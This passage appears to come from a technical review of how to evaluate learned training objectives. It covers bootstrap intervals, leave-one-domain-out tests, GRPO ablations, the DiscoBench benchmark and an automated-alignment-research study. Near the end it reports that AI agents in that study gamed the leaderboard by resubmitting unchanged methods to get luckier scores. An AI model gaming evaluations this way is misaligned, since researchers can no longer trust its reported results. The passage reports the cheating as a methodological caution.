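A few successful runs are weak evidence that an objective is stable. If an objective fails in 45% of runs, five runs will still all succeed about 5% of the time. A failure rate of up to about 26% is still plausible after ten straight successes, and a rate of up to about 10% is plausible after 30.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular runs. A program draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the interquartile mean of the drawn runs, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In a stratified bootstrap, the program draws separately within each dataset, so every dataset keeps its share of the runs. To compare two objectives, the program should compute the difference between their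 interquartile means in each round. If the interval for that difference includes zero, the advantage may not exist.

The bootstrap can't make up for too few runs. Resampling three runs gives only ten different combinations, so the interval is unreliable and usually too narrow. The interval also covers only the variation between training runs on the chosen datasets, so it can't rule out the opposite result on another dataset.

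### Results by dataset, with one domain left out

Reporting results for each dataset can show when an average gain comes from only one of them. If a learned objective improves accuracy by 6.0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 points on four datasets, the average gain is 1.55 points, but it falls to 0.07 without the first dataset. Recomputing the average with each dataset left out in turn requires no new training. If leaving out one dataset changes the conclusion, the conclusion applies mainly to that dataset.

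When Adkins and colleagues left out one of their five robots, the values for each PPO variant shifted, but each variant's position relative to plain PPO stayed mostly the same. This makes their conclusions more credible for similar robots, but it isn't evidence that they hold for games or language models.

Leaving out a whole domain, such as all photographs or all mathematics problems, is better than leaving out one dataset. If someone removes CIFAR-10 from the average and keeps CIFAR-100, the remaining data still include similar small photographs.

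A stricter version also leaves the domain out of the tuning, so the user chooses the hyperparameters on the other domains and tests them on the one left out. In the learning-rate example above, choosing the rate on A and testing on B gives the standard objective 0.76, and the reverse gives it 0.60, for an average of 0.68. The learned objective scores 0.30 and 0.40, an average of 0.35, although it won when both objectives had separate tuning. This test uses results that the sweep has already produced, and it resembles copying an objective and its recommended settings from a paper.

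Leaving a domain out of the search itself would test the search method as well as the objective. This requires a complete search for each domain left out, so only researchers whose search needs little compute are likely to do it. A user who has only the finished objective can't do it.

### Removing parts of the objective

When an objective has a real advantage, an ablation shows which parts are responsible. The experimenter removes one part, retrains and compares the results. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) did this for GRPO in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* GRPO is hand-designed, but the method applies equally to learned objectives with several terms.

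Besides its group-relative advantage, GRPO uses PPO's probability ratio and clip and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Carrino and colleagues trained three small language models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. They tested three changes:

- setting negative advantages to zero, so that the model learns only from answers that beat the group's average
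- removing the ratio and the clip, which leaves the advantage times the gradient of log π
- removing the group comparison as well, so that the raw reward takes the place of the advantage

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks in English. (The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

| Objective | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
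|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| Positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| No ratio or clip | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| No ratio, clip or group comparison | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is essential and that the ratio and clip are unnecessary. The evidence for the first conclusion comes mostly from the smallest model, which learned from positive advantages alone and ended up worse than before training. The other two models lost only 1.6 and 0.3 points under the same condition.

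Removing the ratio and clip raised the five-benchmark average for all three models, but by a point or less. One of the benchmarks, AMC23, has 40 problems, so one more correct answer adds half a point to the average. On two Chinese mathematics benchmarks, the same change raised the averages of the Qwen models by almost four points and lowered Llama's by 3.5. The result of an ablation can therefore depend on the model and the test.

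The result of removing a part can also depend on whether that part was changing any updates. The ratio r equals 1 when training starts on a new batch, and at that point the gradient of r·A equals A times the gradient of log π. If training makes only one update per batch, the clip has no effect, and the versions with and without it are the same algorithm apart from noise. The clip can matter only when several updates reuse the same batch, as in the robot experiments where Schulman and colleagues found it so important. Before discarding a part, the experimenter should log how often it changes an update, both in the test and in the setting where the simpler objective will run.

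In the last row of the table, removing the group comparison also removed all negative feedback, because raw rewards in this study were never negative. Either change could have caused the drop from the row above. An experimenter can separate such effects by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. For learned objectives, it also helps to add each part alone to the standard objective and to retune the learning rate after every change, since removing a term often changes the size of the gradients.

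Ablations take a lot of compute because each version needs several full runs. They can yield a simpler objective with fewer ways to fail, but they don't show that the parts that helped in one setting will help in another.

### DiscoGen and DiscoBench

A user who tests an objective on familiar datasets may unintentionally choose tests on which it does well. Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen so that whoever develops an algorithm does not choose its test data. It generates tasks for agents that write parts of learning algorithms. A short configuration file specifies the area of machine learning, the parts the agent may change, and the datasets for meta-training and meta-testing. Each dataset can be used for meta-training, meta-testing or neither, so nine image datasets and four changeable parts are enough for about 1.7 million tasks.

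DiscoGen first builds only the meta-training part of a task. When the agent finishes, DiscoGen keeps the files the agent was allowed to edit, rebuilds everything else, and adds the meta-test datasets. The agent therefore can't tune its algorithm to those datasets or alter the code that scores it.

DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks. In image classification, agents develop their algorithms on CIFAR-10, MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of flower photographs. The meta-test datasets are CIFAR-100, photographs of cars, 200 classes of small ImageNet pictures, and two versions of CIFAR-10, one corrupted and one with very unequal class sizes. A loss that passes on all five has been tested under many more kinds of change than one moved only from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

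The benchmark combines results from different datasets using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two contestants have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected share of wins for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

After each comparison, a contestant's rating rises if it did better than expected and falls if it did worse. The standard implementations' overall lead over the best agent, which used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, grew from 98 points on meta-training datasets to 146 on meta-test datasets. Under the rating formula, those leads correspond to expected win rates of 64% and 70%.

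That shift is small, and the ratings also depend on how often each agent produced working code. The reruns remove the second problem by giving every agent three working solutions, though they left out a few expensive tasks. In the reruns, the standard implementations rose from 1080 to 1153, and the same agent fell from 1049 to 998. The standard implementations' expected share of wins against the agent rose from 54% to 71%, and for both, the confidence intervals on the two groups of datasets no longer overlap. This is better evidence of meta-overfitting than the overall ratings. On the meta-training datasets alone, the agent would have seemed almost as good as the standard implementations.

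Elo ratings leave out the size of a difference. An objective that wins by a tenth of a point gains as much as one that wins by 30 points, and a collapse counts as one ordinary defeat. The ratings are also relative, so an objective's rating can fall because the others did better. Users need the original scores to judge whether an objective is safe.

In those scores, the ranking of algorithms often changes between datasets within the same task. Goldie and colleagues also found that patterns in the rankings on meta-training datasets almost disappeared on the meta-test datasets. Some of this is probably noise, because each task compared only four algorithms with three runs each. But the results are consistent with their observation that the algorithms with the best meta-training scores generally did not transfer well.

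DiscoBench covers losses, optimisers, network architectures, data processing and other parts of learning algorithms. Agents can change a loss function in ten of its fourteen areas, but the published ratings combine all these parts, so they do not measure how well discovered losses transfer. The most detailed evidence about a loss is the language-modelling example with the factor of 10. Agents developed it on web text and mathematics, and it also did well on computer code and children's stories. Goldie and colleagues picked it by hand because it transferred well, so it shows that such losses exist but not how common they are. The three language models behind the agents date from 2025, and newer models could do better or worse.

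A separate experiment supports using varied tests. Goldie and colleagues had a language model improve an agent's instructions using feedback from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. On the meta-test datasets, which contained new tasks, the agent's rating rose with the number of tasks, from 965 to 978, 991 and 1067. The meta-training ratings showed no such trend and were highest for the instructions developed on five tasks. Selecting by those ratings would therefore have meant choosing instructions that rated 978 on new tasks instead of the ones that rated 1067.

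### Testing complete training methods

Similar tests can apply to a whole training method, including its data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents could change the objective, the training data or both. Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one processor.

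For each kind of behaviour, the agents received scores from three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap scores 32%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. The geometric mean makes it harder for a method to rank first while failing on one benchmark.

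The top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a benchmark that the agents never had access to. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all tests where another model tried to provoke the behaviour in conversation with the trained model. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they treat it as validation data. They treat the conversations, which played no part in that choice, as the real test. Anyone who tries several learned objectives in a new setting likewise needs one dataset for choosing among them and a separate one for estimating the chosen objective's advantage.

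The study shows that methods from an automated search can work on new tests and larger models, but it provides less evidence about new objectives. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference training, mostly with DPO. The main comparisons were with untrained models and with ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not refine them after seeing results. A standard method with the same amount of tuning would be a harder baseline to beat. Each method was also tested only on the behaviour for which the agents had developed it.

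The agents' attempts to cheat are one reason to use new seeds. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. Retraining the leading candidates with new seeds, and ranking them only by the new scores, would remove the advantage of an earlier lucky score.
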